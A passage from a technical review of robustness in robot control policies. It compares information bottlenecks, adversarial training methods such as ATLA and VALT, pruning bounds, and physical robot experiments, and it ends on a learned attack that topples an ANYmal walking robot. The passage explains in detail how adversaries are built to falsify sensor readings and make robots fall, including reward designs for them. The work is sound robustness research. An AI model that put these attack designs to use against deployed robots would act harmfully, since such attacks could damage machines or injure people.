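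$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \lambda\big[\log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\big].$$

The bracketed term is the negative of the number of bits the policy uses, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per bit. Training adjusts $\lambda$ until the policy uses a chosen average number of bits.

Prediction reduces the number of bits needed. Suppose the latent has to indicate whether a foot is on the ground. If $m$ gives both answers a probability of 50%, encoding the answer takes one bit. If $m$ gives the correct answer a probability of 95%, it takes only 0.07 bits. When the answer is the one $m$ gave 5%, it takes 4.3 bits, but if that happens 5% of the time, the average is 0.29 bits. An ordinary bottleneck compares every latent with the same fixed distribution, so it counts the information about the foot again at every step, even when nothing unexpected has happened.

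The policy can also use fewer bits by behaving predictably. In a driving simulation, the compressed policy overtook less often and left more space behind the car in front. It used more bits when another car was within 15 metres. A simulated walker took longer strides, because each contact with the ground required extra bits.

With a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, the walker's return was 3,562. A bottleneck with a recurrent network earned 1,978, and bottlenecks that compressed each observation separately earned about 530. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies limited to few bits often earn less on the training task. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) later reported that Robust Predictable Control earned less than the same algorithm without compression on five of six tasks. On a simulated humanoid, it averaged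 53 points, compared with 317 without compression.

In Robust Predictable Control, the critic receives the uncompressed state while the policy receives the compressed latent, as in asymmetric actor-critic training. Eysenbach and colleagues didn't vary what the critic received, so their experiments don't test the effect of privileged information.

### Which perturbations an adversary chose

The robustness tests used standard simulated robots: HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have two legs, and Ant, which has four.

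| Test | Perturbation | Robot | Chosen by an adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing readings | Each observation disappears with a fixed probability | HalfCheetah, Walker2d | No |
| Changed physics | A fixed factor increases the body's mass or reduces friction | Ant | No |
| Attack on the robot's state | A gradient search moves the robot to a nearby state with a low expected return, starting from 20 states per policy | Ant | Yes |
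| Attack on the readings | At every time step, three gradient steps search for a false reading that leads to an action with a low expected return | Ant | Yes |

The compressed policies did better in all four tests. When a reading was missing, the policy acted on the predicted latent in its place. Under attack, Ant flipped over if its policy used three or more bits per observation, but stayed upright with fewer. The attack test isolates the effect of compression fairly well because it compared policies with different bit budgets. The test with missing readings compared the compressed policies with controllers from other methods, such as a standard policy with a separately learned prediction model, so it doesn't isolate that effect.

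Why compression helped is less clear. Ignoring false readings can't explain the result of the attack on the robot's state, because all the readings in that test were accurate. A safer gait might explain it. The uncompressed Ant was most vulnerable just before its feet left the ground, and a policy that avoids unpredictable moments may avoid such movements. If so, part of the robustness came from how the robot moved rather than from the information its latent excluded.

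The attack on the readings was also fairly weak because it minimised the expected return from one action at a time, whereas Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary planned a sequence of false readings.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that a policy running on predictions alone can't do much worse than one that keeps observing, provided it uses few enough bits. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the guarantee is informative only below about 0.03 bits per step. The tested policies used at least 0.1 bits, so this theorem doesn't explain their robustness.

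### Does using fewer bits make a policy robust?

Eysenbach and colleagues argue that if a policy ignores 99.9% of the bits it receives, corrupting a random bit is unlikely to change its behaviour. An adversary, however, would look for the 0.1% that the policy uses rather than choose bits at random.

The bottleneck limits the number of bits in the representation, regardless of how small a change would corrupt them. Suppose one sensor reads 10 on ice and −10 on firm ground, and another reads 0.1 and −0.1. Each provides one bit, so the bottleneck treats them the same. But an adversary that can shift readings by 0.2 can reverse the sign of the second sensor's reading and not the first's.

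Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, found a similar failure in training. They built a classification problem in which the sign of one input, with magnitude up to 10, always gave the correct label. The sign of a second input, with magnitude up to 1, was right 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first input. The trained classifier also used the second input, and an attack that shifted that input by 1 fooled it.

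Their main experiments were on image classifiers. Against a single-step gradient attack on handwritten digits, classifiers with a bottleneck seemed much more robust than ordinary ones. But some classifiers beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing even at the largest perturbation, which should have been impossible because an attacker could turn every image the same grey. The attack was therefore missing images that would have fooled them. When Korshunova and colleagues used a smaller perturbation but more steps, and repeated the search from new starting points, they reduced accuracy to zero.

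On colour photographs, the strongest attacks reduced ordinary classifiers to zero and the best bottleneck classifier to 15.8%, with large differences between training runs. Korshunova and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence. Robots may differ from image classifiers, but the attack on Ant's readings took only three gradient steps, so it too could have missed harmful readings and made the compressed policies look more robust than they were. (A bottleneck may still be useful alongside another defence. *IB-RAR* (2023) reports that adding one improved the robustness of image classifiers with adversarial training.)

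Compression could also remove evidence of an attack. Suppose three sensors each identify ice correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right 97.2% of the time and takes one bit to store. Recording whether the sensors agreed, which could help reveal an attack on one of them, would take another 0.84 bits but add only 0.05 bits of information about the ice. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bottleneck therefore discards the record of agreement.

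If an adversary then makes one sensor always wrong, the vote is right only 81% of the time. The sensors disagree in 99% of cases instead of 27%, which would be a clear warning, but the latent no longer contains information about the disagreement. This is only a calculation, and neither He and colleagues nor Eysenbach and colleagues tested for the effect. It suggests that a privileged target such as friction is incomplete if the robot may be attacked, because the latent also needs to retain signs that a sensor is wrong.

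### Compression in recent robot controllers

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a control policy with an information bottleneck and then test it against an adversary. You et al. tested Robust Predictable Control with random noise and changed masses. Under moderate noise in the readings, whether it did better than the uncompressed policy depends on the measure. It kept 91.9% of its unperturbed reward, compared with 90.7% for the uncompressed policy. But its unperturbed reward was lower, so under noise it earned only 0.57 on a scale where 1 is the best method's reward, while the uncompressed policy earned 0.72.

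The form of compression can also affect normal performance. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a fixed limit on the number of image tokens, which the policy allocated according to its instructions, raised success on simulated manipulation tasks from 83.2% to 97.0%. A Gaussian penalty like the one in the Historical Information Bottleneck lowered success. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) notes that strong compression may improve robustness but remove helpful heuristics.

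Researchers have attacked related controllers for other purposes. *ARB4WM* (2026) is a benchmark of attacks on controllers that use a learned model of the world, and *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) attacks a vision-language-action model to check a theoretical limit on combining capability and robustness. Compressed policies could be tested with stricter methods that already exist. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared other defences using three kinds of learned attack, trained separately against each policy, and ran each attack for 1,000 episodes.

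## What adversarial training costs under normal conditions

Adversarial training aims for robustness directly, by training the policy on the false readings or forces that an attacker would choose. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how an expected attack can change a policy's behaviour. An agent has to cross a deep valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In clear weather it may prefer the short bridge, but in fog the wide one is safer.

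Suppose an agent earns 10 points for taking a short route over a narrow bridge, 8 for taking a long route over a wide bridge, and 0 for falling. If an adversary can falsify the agent's position reading by enough to make it fall off the narrow bridge, the policy with the best worst-case return takes the wide bridge and earns 2 points less whenever there is no attack. Even perfect training can't avoid this loss unless the agent can tell when it is under attack. A neural network may lose more than 2 points because it has to learn a harder task with the same number of weights.

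Most measurements of how much adversarial training reduces performance under normal conditions come from simulated robots whose policies receive nearly the full state, so privileged information has little to add. The results give a reference point for controllers trained with privileged information, but we can learn almost nothing from them about its effect.

### Why one attack is not enough

The usual test robots are HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and the one-legged Hopper. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the error in each false reading is usually 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. Nakanishi and colleagues apply these limits after each controller has rescaled its readings, so a limit of 0.15 can allow an error of more degrees for one controller than for another. Using the same limit for all sensors is also a simplification, since a real attacker might control one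 sensor completely and have no access to another.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the learned adversary, ran several attacks on the same undefended HalfCheetah policy, with the same limit each time.

| Attack | How it chooses the false reading | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7,117 |
| Critic attack | Follows the gradient of a critic towards lower expected return | 5,761 |
| Random noise | Draws it at random | 5,486 |
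| Maximal action difference | Searches for the reading that changes the action most | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa | Trains a new critic for the attack and searches for the reading whose action it scores lowest | 489 |
| Learned adversary (SA-RL) | Learns by reinforcement learning to minimise the return of the whole run | −660 |

The critic attack did less harm than random noise. Anyone who tested only these two would have concluded that the policy keeps more than three quarters of its return under attack.

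The maximal action difference attack tests how sharply the policy reacts to small changes in its readings. A large change in the action may do little harm, though, if it comes while the foot is in the air. A learned adversary can make changes that have little immediate effect but lead to a fall several steps later. It is hard to train, however, because on Ant it must choose changes to 111 numbers at every step. In the PA-AD attack, a trained network chooses only the direction in which to push the robot's action, which has just eight numbers on Ant. A numerical search then finds a false reading that pushes the action that way.

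No single attack is always the strongest. One of Nakanishi and colleagues' Hopper controllers earned a return of 3,310 without an attack and at least 3,219 under seven of their eight attacks. The eighth, a version of SA-RL, reduced its return to 650. An attack's strength also depends on the algorithm that trains the adversary. PPO learns only from fresh runs of the current policy, while SAC also reuses old ones. One defended Ant controller earned 3,351 under PA-AD when PPO trained the adversary and 68 when SAC did. Nakanishi and colleagues therefore used about 70 training runs to find the strongest PPO adversary against a controller, and they report the lowest score across all the attacks as the worst case.

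### An adversary that pushes

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy $\mu$ together with an adversary $\nu$ that applies forces to the robot. Both receive the same state, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, as in the learned attack:

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a^{\mu}_t, a^{\nu}_t)\Big].$$

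RARL alternates between training the policy against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against a frozen policy. If the adversary never changed, the policy could learn to counter only that adversary's pushes.

The adversary learned pushes that make physical sense. One task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed to increase the lean. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up. The cart could have countered a push the other way more easily, by slowing down.

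Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method and compared the best ones without any disturbance. The adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 on Walker2d, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for ordinary training. On Hopper and a simulated swimmer, it scored about 1% lower. The average over all 50 policies was higher with adversarial training on all four tasks. Adversarial training therefore reduced normal performance very little here and sometimes improved it. Pinto and colleagues compare it to training on hard examples, since the adversary keeps putting the robot in situations it handles badly.

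Pinto and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each finished policy, and the RARL policies again did better. They also coped better with changed masses and friction. But these adversaries change the robot's motion and leave its readings accurate, so training against false readings may reduce normal performance more. The reduction also depends on the size of the forces. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make training unstable, and a strong enough adversary can prevent the robot from doing the task.

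### An adversary that falsifies the readings

Zhang and colleagues used the same alternation against false readings, in a method called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). They tested it with and without a recurrent memory, and also with the smoothness penalty from their earlier defence. This penalty discourages the policy from acting differently on similar readings. Each entry gives the nominal return, followed by the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

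| Controller | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no memory | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| ATLA, with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
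| ATLA, with memory and smoothing | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Without memory, adversarial training lowered nominal return by 14% to 30%. With memory, it raised nominal return on three robots and lowered it by 1.5% on Ant, but the ordinary recurrent policies used as the baseline were poor on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Compared with the better ordinary policy, with or without memory, ATLA with memory had 12% lower nominal return on Walker2d and 19% lower on HalfCheetah.

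Among the adversarially trained policies, those with memory had higher nominal and worst-case returns on every robot, possibly because they could check each reading against earlier ones, which a memoryless policy cannot do. For example, if a joint is at 10 degrees and turning at 50 degrees per second, it should be near 11 degrees 0.02 seconds later, so a reading of 8 is suspicious. This result is encouraging for history encoders, but only when they are combined with adversarial training. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary recurrent policy did even worse under attack than the memoryless one.

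The smoothness penalty alone can substantially reduce nominal return. On a memoryless HalfCheetah policy, it raised worst-case return from −660 to 3,028 but cut nominal return nearly in half, to 3,632. On Hopper, nominal return was only 1,436 at the penalty's strongest setting. But adding the penalty to ATLA and memory on HalfCheetah raised both returns. The nominal return lost for each point of robustness doesn't seem to be fixed, and a good combination of methods can reduce nominal return less than a single method at full strength.

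Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each setting and reported the one with median robustness, so that one lucky training run would not decide the result. Returns still vary a lot between runs of the same policy. For example, the recurrent, smoothed Hopper policy has a worst-case return of 1,772 with a standard deviation of 802.

A simulator has both the true state and the false reading, so training could use either. Zhang and colleagues remark that performance was worse when they used the true state to train the policy and its advantage estimate (a measure of how much better an action turned out than expected). This doesn't test a privileged critic, because the policy also trained on the true state, and they don't report a version in which only the critic received it.

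### Letting the critic find the attack

Training a second agent roughly doubles the simulated experience that ATLA needs. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this with virtual alternative training, or VALT. Since the adversary's return is the robot's return with the sign reversed, the critic that scores the robot's actions can also find harmful readings. Let $V(s, \hat s)$ be the return to expect when the true state is $s$ and the policy acts on the false reading $\hat s$. Starting from a uniform choice among the permitted readings, VALT favours harmful ones:

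$$\nu(\hat s \mid s) \propto \exp\big(-V(s, \hat s)/\alpha\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a temperature. Suppose only two false readings are possible, and they lead to expected returns of 10 and 2. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the adversary chooses the more harmful one 50.2% of the time, which is almost random. With $\alpha = 4$, the adversary chooses it 88% of the time. This version is called VALT-SOFT. A second version, VALT-EPS, mixes random noise with the worst reading that a short gradient search can find.

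VALT's critic scores each action using the true state, although the policy chose that action from a false reading. The asymmetric actor-critic divides information in the same way, and in VALT the privileged information is the untampered reading. This is some reason to think that such a critic is compatible with adversarial training. But the ablations vary where the adversary enters training, not the critic's input, so it is unknown how much the true state contributes.

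The table again gives nominal return and then the lowest return under attack, for the model from the median training run.

| Robot | Ordinary SAC | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |

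On Walker2d, VALT-SOFT reduced nominal return by 4.5% and raised worst-case return from 337 to 4,981. On Ant, it caused no measurable loss, but the ordinary controller's runs varied so widely (a standard deviation of 1,852) that a moderate loss could have gone undetected. Adversarial training could add little on Hopper because the ordinary controller was already robust. The loss on HalfCheetah was large, at 45% for VALT-EPS.

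Whether that is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If an attack occurs in a fraction $q$ of runs, the ordinary HalfCheetah controller averages $10{,}985(1-q) - 51q$ and VALT-EPS averages $6{,}027(1-q) + 4{,}647q$. The robust controller comes out ahead only if $q$ exceeds 51%. For VALT-SOFT on Walker2d, the break-even point is about 5%. (This treats a fall as merely a low score. If falls break robots or injure people, robustness pays off much sooner.)

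The HalfCheetah figure also overstates the practical loss, because it assumes perfect sensors. With random noise under the same limit as the attacks, the ordinary controller's score dropped to 6,411 and VALT-EPS scored 5,900, so the gap shrank from 45% to 8%. On Ant, noise alone cut the ordinary controller's score from 6,583 to 996, while VALT-SOFT still scored 6,552. A physical robot never has noise-free readings, so part of what adversarial training gives up may be a fast, fragile gait that wouldn't work outside the simulator. But real sensor noise may be much smaller than the noise in these tests, in which case more of the gap would remain.

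#### How much of the data to attack

Nakanishi and colleagues also varied how much of the training experience the robot gathered under attack. For HalfCheetah with VALT-SOFT, without the smoothness penalty:

- With no attacks during data collection, the nominal return was 9,083 and the worst-case return 1,290.
- With attacks on half of it, they were 7,782 and 2,660.
- With attacks throughout, they were 6,100 and 3,329.

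Attacking half of data collection instead of none lowered nominal return by 1,301 points and raised worst-case return by 1,370. Attacking all of it lowered nominal return by another 1,682 points and raised worst-case return by only another 669. All three versions used the adversary when updating the networks, so the comparison isolates the effect of attacks on data collection.

Ant showed no such steady trade-off. With the smoothness penalty, its nominal returns at the same three shares were 6,062, 6,719 and 6,069, and its worst-case returns were 40, 2,757 and 2,908. Collecting all the data under attack made training less reliable, and 3 of 8 runs got stuck with poor policies. Gradually lowering the temperature from 1,000 to 4 fixed this, because the policy learned to walk under near-random noise before it faced strong attacks. Its final nominal return was 6,420 and its worst-case return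 was 3,022, both higher than with strong attacks from the start.

Training only the critic against an adversary can be worse than no adversarial training. When the critic's estimates assumed an adversary but the policy trained only on unperturbed readings, learning on Ant collapsed, and VALT-EPS scored about 3 points even without an attack. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that the estimates became far too pessimistic because the critic's training kept turning up harmful readings that the policy never learned to handle.

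The remaining cost is computing time. Training HalfCheetah took 4.2 hours with ordinary SAC and about 10 with either version of VALT.

### Pruning and a bound that can't get worse

Another way to make a policy less sensitive is to remove some of its weights. Pedley and colleagues study this procedure, called pruning, and prove a limit on the gap between nominal and worst-case return:

$$\text{gap} \le \alpha\, c\, \tilde L\, \varepsilon.$$

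The constant $\alpha$ is the large constant from the earlier bound on adversarial loss (not VALT's temperature), and $c$ depends on how random the policy's actions are. $\tilde L$ is an upper bound on how fast the network's output can change with its input. It is calculated by measuring the size of each layer's weights and multiplying these measures together. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of the measures, so it can't increase $\tilde L$.

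*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* has a broader title than its theorem supports, since the theorem covers only the bound. Suppose a network copies its input $x$ into two hidden units and outputs 10 times the first minus 10 times the second. The output is always 0, so no false reading can change it, and $\tilde L$ is 20. Pruning the second output weight improves the guarantee by lowering $\tilde L$ to 14.1, but it makes the network less robust. The network now outputs $10x$, so a false reading that shifts $x$ by 0.1 shifts the output by 1.

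Pruning can also remove weights the robot needs to walk. A second theorem bounds the total shortfall under attack, relative to any comparison policy, using three terms: the unpruned policy's nominal shortfall, the performance lost by pruning, and the pruned policy's robustness gap. More pruning tends to increase the second term and can only reduce the third, so a moderate amount may be best. The guarantee assumes the weights stay fixed after pruning. If training continues, the remaining weights can grow and loosen the bound again.

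In simulations of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, Pedley and colleagues report that pruned policies have up to 25% higher certified robustness than the baseline and keep at least 95% of its nominal performance. But the attacks they list are random noise, a critic attack, maximal action difference and Robust Sarsa. None of these is a learned adversary, so the pruned policies' true worst-case performance could be considerably lower than under these attacks.

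### A robot that would not drive down the hallway

The most pessimistic results come from a physical robot. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network recognises gestures in camera images that switch the robot on and off. A second converts a laser scan of 541 numbers into one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "left forward". Both networks learned from labelled examples, not from reward.

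For the camera network, Lechner and colleagues used standard adversarial training, which replaces each training image $x_i$ with the most harmful nearby image:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert \tilde x - x_i\rVert < \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f_\theta(\tilde x)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $y_i$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Each colour value could change by one or two steps on its 256-step scale, which people can't notice. A two-step change was enough to make an ordinarily trained network mistake a stop gesture for a start gesture.

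For the laser network, Lechner and colleagues used a generalisation of adversarial training called safety-domain training. It keeps the ordinary loss and adds the worst loss over sets of possible scans. Every scan in these sets shows something less than 20 cm in front of the robot, and any command that doesn't move the robot forward counts as correct. Training minimised a calculated upper limit on the worst loss, so it could guarantee correct behaviour across a whole set. They increased the strictness in stages and drove the robot through seven scenarios with each network.

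| Requirement | Accuracy on new scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Don't drive forward if three neighbouring rays are under 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| The same for a single ray | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| The same, with the other rays reaching up to 4 metres instead of 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, but a manipulated scan could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm in front of it. The networks trained with safety domains were immune to that attack, but every one of them failed to drive around a set of boxes or down a narrow hallway.

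A network's accuracy does not reliably predict what the robot will do. With ordinary training, the camera network was 98.4% accurate on new images and misread two gestures over its seven scenarios. Adversarial training with changes of one colour step lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points, to 92.8%, but it still misread two gestures. With changes of two steps, its accuracy was 71.9% and it misread 18. The laser network, by comparison, lost 7.9 points at its first step and failed two scenarios.

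Lechner and colleagues distinguish three patterns of error:

- A **transient error** occurs at an isolated input, while the network is right about everything close to it. One camera frame might switch the robot on by mistake.
- A **systematic error** affects all inputs, as when a robot always steers too far to the left.
- A **conditional error** is confined to one part of the input range, where the average loss is high although it is low elsewhere.

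The camera network's 18 errors were spread over all seven scenarios, and Lechner and colleagues interpret them as transient. The laser network's errors were conditional. At the first two levels of strictness, it failed only when driving forward in situations close to the boundary of the forbidden sets, such as a narrow hallway, where the walls are near but going forward is correct. Average accuracy would hide this pattern, which matters for safety certification because a guarantee about one set of inputs can shift errors to inputs just outside it.

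They also offer a proof that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. It shows that, under their assumptions, the trained network's expected loss is no higher inside the safety domains than outside them. This result compares two parts of one network's input range, not the network with an ordinarily trained one. To attribute the errors near the boundary to the training, they have to assume that distant examples don't influence each other and that retraining alone wouldn't change a network's errors. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem, but it covers one robot and seven scenarios.

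The training method may also be partly responsible for the complete failure at the strictest level. The limit it calculates can overestimate the true worst-case loss, which makes the network more cautious than required. The network trained at the strictest level was right on only 57.3% of its own training scans, so it had never learned the task.

A follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), tested whether five newer techniques had removed the problem, using 456 trained models across three real-world robot tasks. The techniques improved robustness, but the loss of nominal accuracy from adversarial training still outweighed these improvements by an order of magnitude. Adversarial training worked best when it combined several techniques. This fits the later pattern in simulation, where ATLA did best with both memory and a smoothness penalty.

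### Why the later results look better

The 2021 conclusion is too general to describe the field today. VALT on Walker2d and Ant, and ATLA with memory and smoothing on Ant, became much more robust while losing 6% or less of their normal performance. But the loss on HalfCheetah was still 45%, and the two groups of experiments differ in ways that would make the losses larger in the earlier group.

Lechner and colleagues trained their networks to reproduce fixed labels. The correct label in the narrow hallway is "forward", and training cannot find a safer way to get the same result. A policy trained on reward, however, can change its gait, as the agent in the valley can change bridges. The laser network also learned from less data, with 2,705 scans compared with a million simulated steps for VALT's HalfCheetah policy. Finally, the laser network had to satisfy a guarantee for every scan in a large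 set, whereas the simulated policies only had to withstand the attacks that researchers found.

A student that learns to match a privileged teacher resembles both groups of experiments. It copies fixed targets, as the laser network did, but the simulator can supply as many of them as the engineers want. Neither group includes such a student. The results showing little loss of normal performance also come entirely from simulation, where the researchers could measure reward but not whether the robot would get down the hallway.

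## A learned attack on the ANYmal walking controller

Learned attacks also work on a physical walking robot. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, made an ANYmal lose its balance on flat ground by combining small errors in its estimate of its tilt with ordinary walking commands. The robot's controller, which three members of the team had helped design, had learned from a privileged teacher and was one of the most robust available.

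Shi and colleagues also attacked a much simpler controller in simulation. Some of the most striking numbers come from that controller, and the two sets of results are easy to mix up.

| | Blind policy | Miki policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 48 numbers describing the command, the body and the joints | The same 48, plus 208 terrain heights and 85 numbers for recent history and gait phase |
| Memory | None | Recurrent network |
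| Training | Plain reinforcement learning | Student of a privileged teacher |
| Main attack | Pushes on the body of up to 100 newtons along each axis | False orientation, harmful commands and small forces on the feet |
| Where the attack ran | Simulation | Simulation and a real robot |

### How the Miki policy weighs the map against the body

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Miki policy. ANYmal's blind controller of 2020 had to bump into a step to find it. The Miki policy has a map of the ground, so it can lift a foot before it hits the step. But the map is often wrong. Snow and tall grass look like solid obstacles, and water can be missing from the map because it reflects the sensor's light.

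*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes the map the robots used in the competition. It covered a square 8 metres wide around the robot, divided into 4 cm cells, each storing one height. A graphics processor on the robot updated the map 20 or 45 times a second, depending on the robot's sensors. The controller takes its 208 heights from circles around the four feet.

The teacher receives exact terrain heights, along with privileged information such as friction, contact forces and external forces on the body. The student receives only a noisy map and readings from sensors in the robot's body. Miki and colleagues simulated three kinds of map. In 60% of training runs, the map had only small errors. In 30%, it was offset, as happens when the robot loses track of its position, and in 10% the noise was so strong that the map was useless.

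The student's history encoder, which they call the belief encoder, has to work out how far to trust the map. At each step it receives the body readings $o^p_t$, the noisy heights $\tilde o^e_t$ and its memory $h_t$:

$$e_t = g_e(\tilde o^e_t), \qquad (b'_t, h_{t+1}) = \mathrm{GRU}(o^p_t, e_t, h_t),$$

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\big(g_a(b'_t)\big), \qquad b_t = g_b(b'_t) + \alpha_t \odot e_t.$$

A small network, $g_e$, compresses the heights into terrain features $e_t$. The GRU, a recurrent network that learns how much of its memory to overwrite, combines these features with the body readings into an intermediate estimate $b'_t$. A second small network, $g_a$, turns that estimate into the gate $\alpha_t$, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each terrain feature. The final latent $b_t$ is the sum of the terrain features scaled by the gate and the output of a third network, $g_b$, which takes the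 intermediate estimate as input.

Suppose one terrain feature has the value 2 when the map shows a step ahead. With a gate of 0.9, it adds 1.8 to the latent. If the foot has just gone through the supposed step, the gate might drop to 0.05, and the feature would add only 0.1. The map can still have some influence, because the terrain features also enter the GRU ungated.

The student learns by minimizing two losses. One is the squared difference between its actions and the teacher's, and the other is the squared error of a decoder that reconstructs the exact heights and the privileged information from the latent. The training data come from the student's own runs, as they did for ANYmal's earlier student.

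The decoder also let Miki and colleagues inspect the robot's estimate of the ground's height. The estimate dropped when the robot stepped on a soft obstacle that the map showed as solid, and rose when the robot touched a transparent obstacle missing from the map. With its sensors covered, the robot could no longer prepare for stairs, but it still climbed them.

The policy's record outdoors was excellent. It completed an hour-long Alpine hike in the time recommended for people, and in the Subterranean Challenge it carried four ANYmals more than 1,700 metres without a fall. (The blind controller of Lee and colleagues had walked in an earlier round, the Urban Circuit.)

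All of this concerns errors in the map. The encoder has no similar gate for the body readings, which enter the GRU directly and, through $b'_t$, help determine how much the robot relies on the map. Shi and colleagues falsified one of these readings.

### What the adversary can change

Earlier work on attacking legged robots had often given the attacker unusual powers. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, searched for harmful changes to the joint torques of two simulated robots, and found that the four-legged Ant was vulnerable and the two-legged Humanoid was not. Shi and colleagues object that extreme torque failures are rare in practice and that Ant is a very simplified robot. They wanted an attack made of things that go wrong in the field, so they chose three channels for the Miki policy:

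- In the command channel, the adversary sets the requested forward and sideways speeds within 0.5 metres per second and the turning speed within 0.5 radians per second.
- In the observation channel, it adds an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimated roll, pitch and yaw.
- In the perturbation channel, it applies forces of up to 15 newtons to the feet, about the weight of a 1.5 kg bag, to imitate stumbles and slips.

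The adversary can change each value by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. An orientation error therefore takes at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its maximum of 3 degrees, and at least 0.4 seconds to go from one extreme to the other. The requested speed can change at a rate of at most 2.5 metres per second squared.

The attack does not change the joint readings, because modern joint sensors have negligible errors. Orientation is harder to measure. The robot's software estimates it from motion sensors and a model of the robot's movement, and both contribute errors. The robot's "down" direction is represented by a unit vector, and a roll error of 3 degrees changes one of its components by only about 0.05.

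Shi and colleagues also did not alter the terrain heights. They suspect that these are vulnerable too, but doubt that their method is the best way to generate sequences of 208 false heights. So their attack does not test the gate against errors in the terrain heights, which the gate was designed to handle.

The adversary is a neural network that receives the same observations as the policy it attacks, with no privileged information. Training the adversary requires running the controller many times, but not access to the controller's weights or training process.

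### A reward for making the robot fall

In the attacks on simulated robots described earlier, the adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's reward. Shi and colleagues tried this reward, but the robot didn't fall.

A walking controller's reward has many parts. It includes penalties for missing the commanded speed, for instance, and for straining the motors. After a fall, the reward is simply 0. Suppose a robot that staggers about loses 0.2 points per step. An adversary with the reversed reward would earn 200 points by keeping it staggering for 1,000 steps, but only 20 by knocking it over after 100. The adversary does best by annoying the robot for as long as possible. (Reversing the reward worked better on HalfCheetah and Ant because those robots earn most of their points by moving forward, so a fall costs them a lot.)

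Shi and colleagues therefore gave the adversary its own objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\Big] - \lambda \prod_i \lVert \theta_i \rVert_\infty.$$

The first term subtracts 1 point from the adversary's score for every step the robot survives. In the staggering example, the adversary would lose 1,000 points by letting the robot keep staggering and only 100 by knocking it over early.

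That penalty alone gives little guidance, since at first every attack fails and they all score about the same. The auxiliary reward gives partial credit:

$$r^{\text{aux}}_t = 0.1\,g_z + 0.05\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + 5\sum_j \max\Big(0, \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1\Big).$$

Here $g_z$ is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips over, $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches, and the last term counts motor torques $\tau_j$ beyond their limits. The adversary scores −1.1 per step if the robot walks calmly and −0.85 if it leans 60 degrees and rolls at 2 radians per second, even if the robot then recovers. The adversary can learn from this small improvement during training.

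The ablations support this design. The full objective converged after 240 training iterations. Without the terms for leaning and shaking, the adversary still succeeded but needed 650 iterations, and without the torque term it needed 720. Without the survival penalty, the adversary failed, probably because it earned reward while the robot shook and would have stopped earning it once the robot fell.

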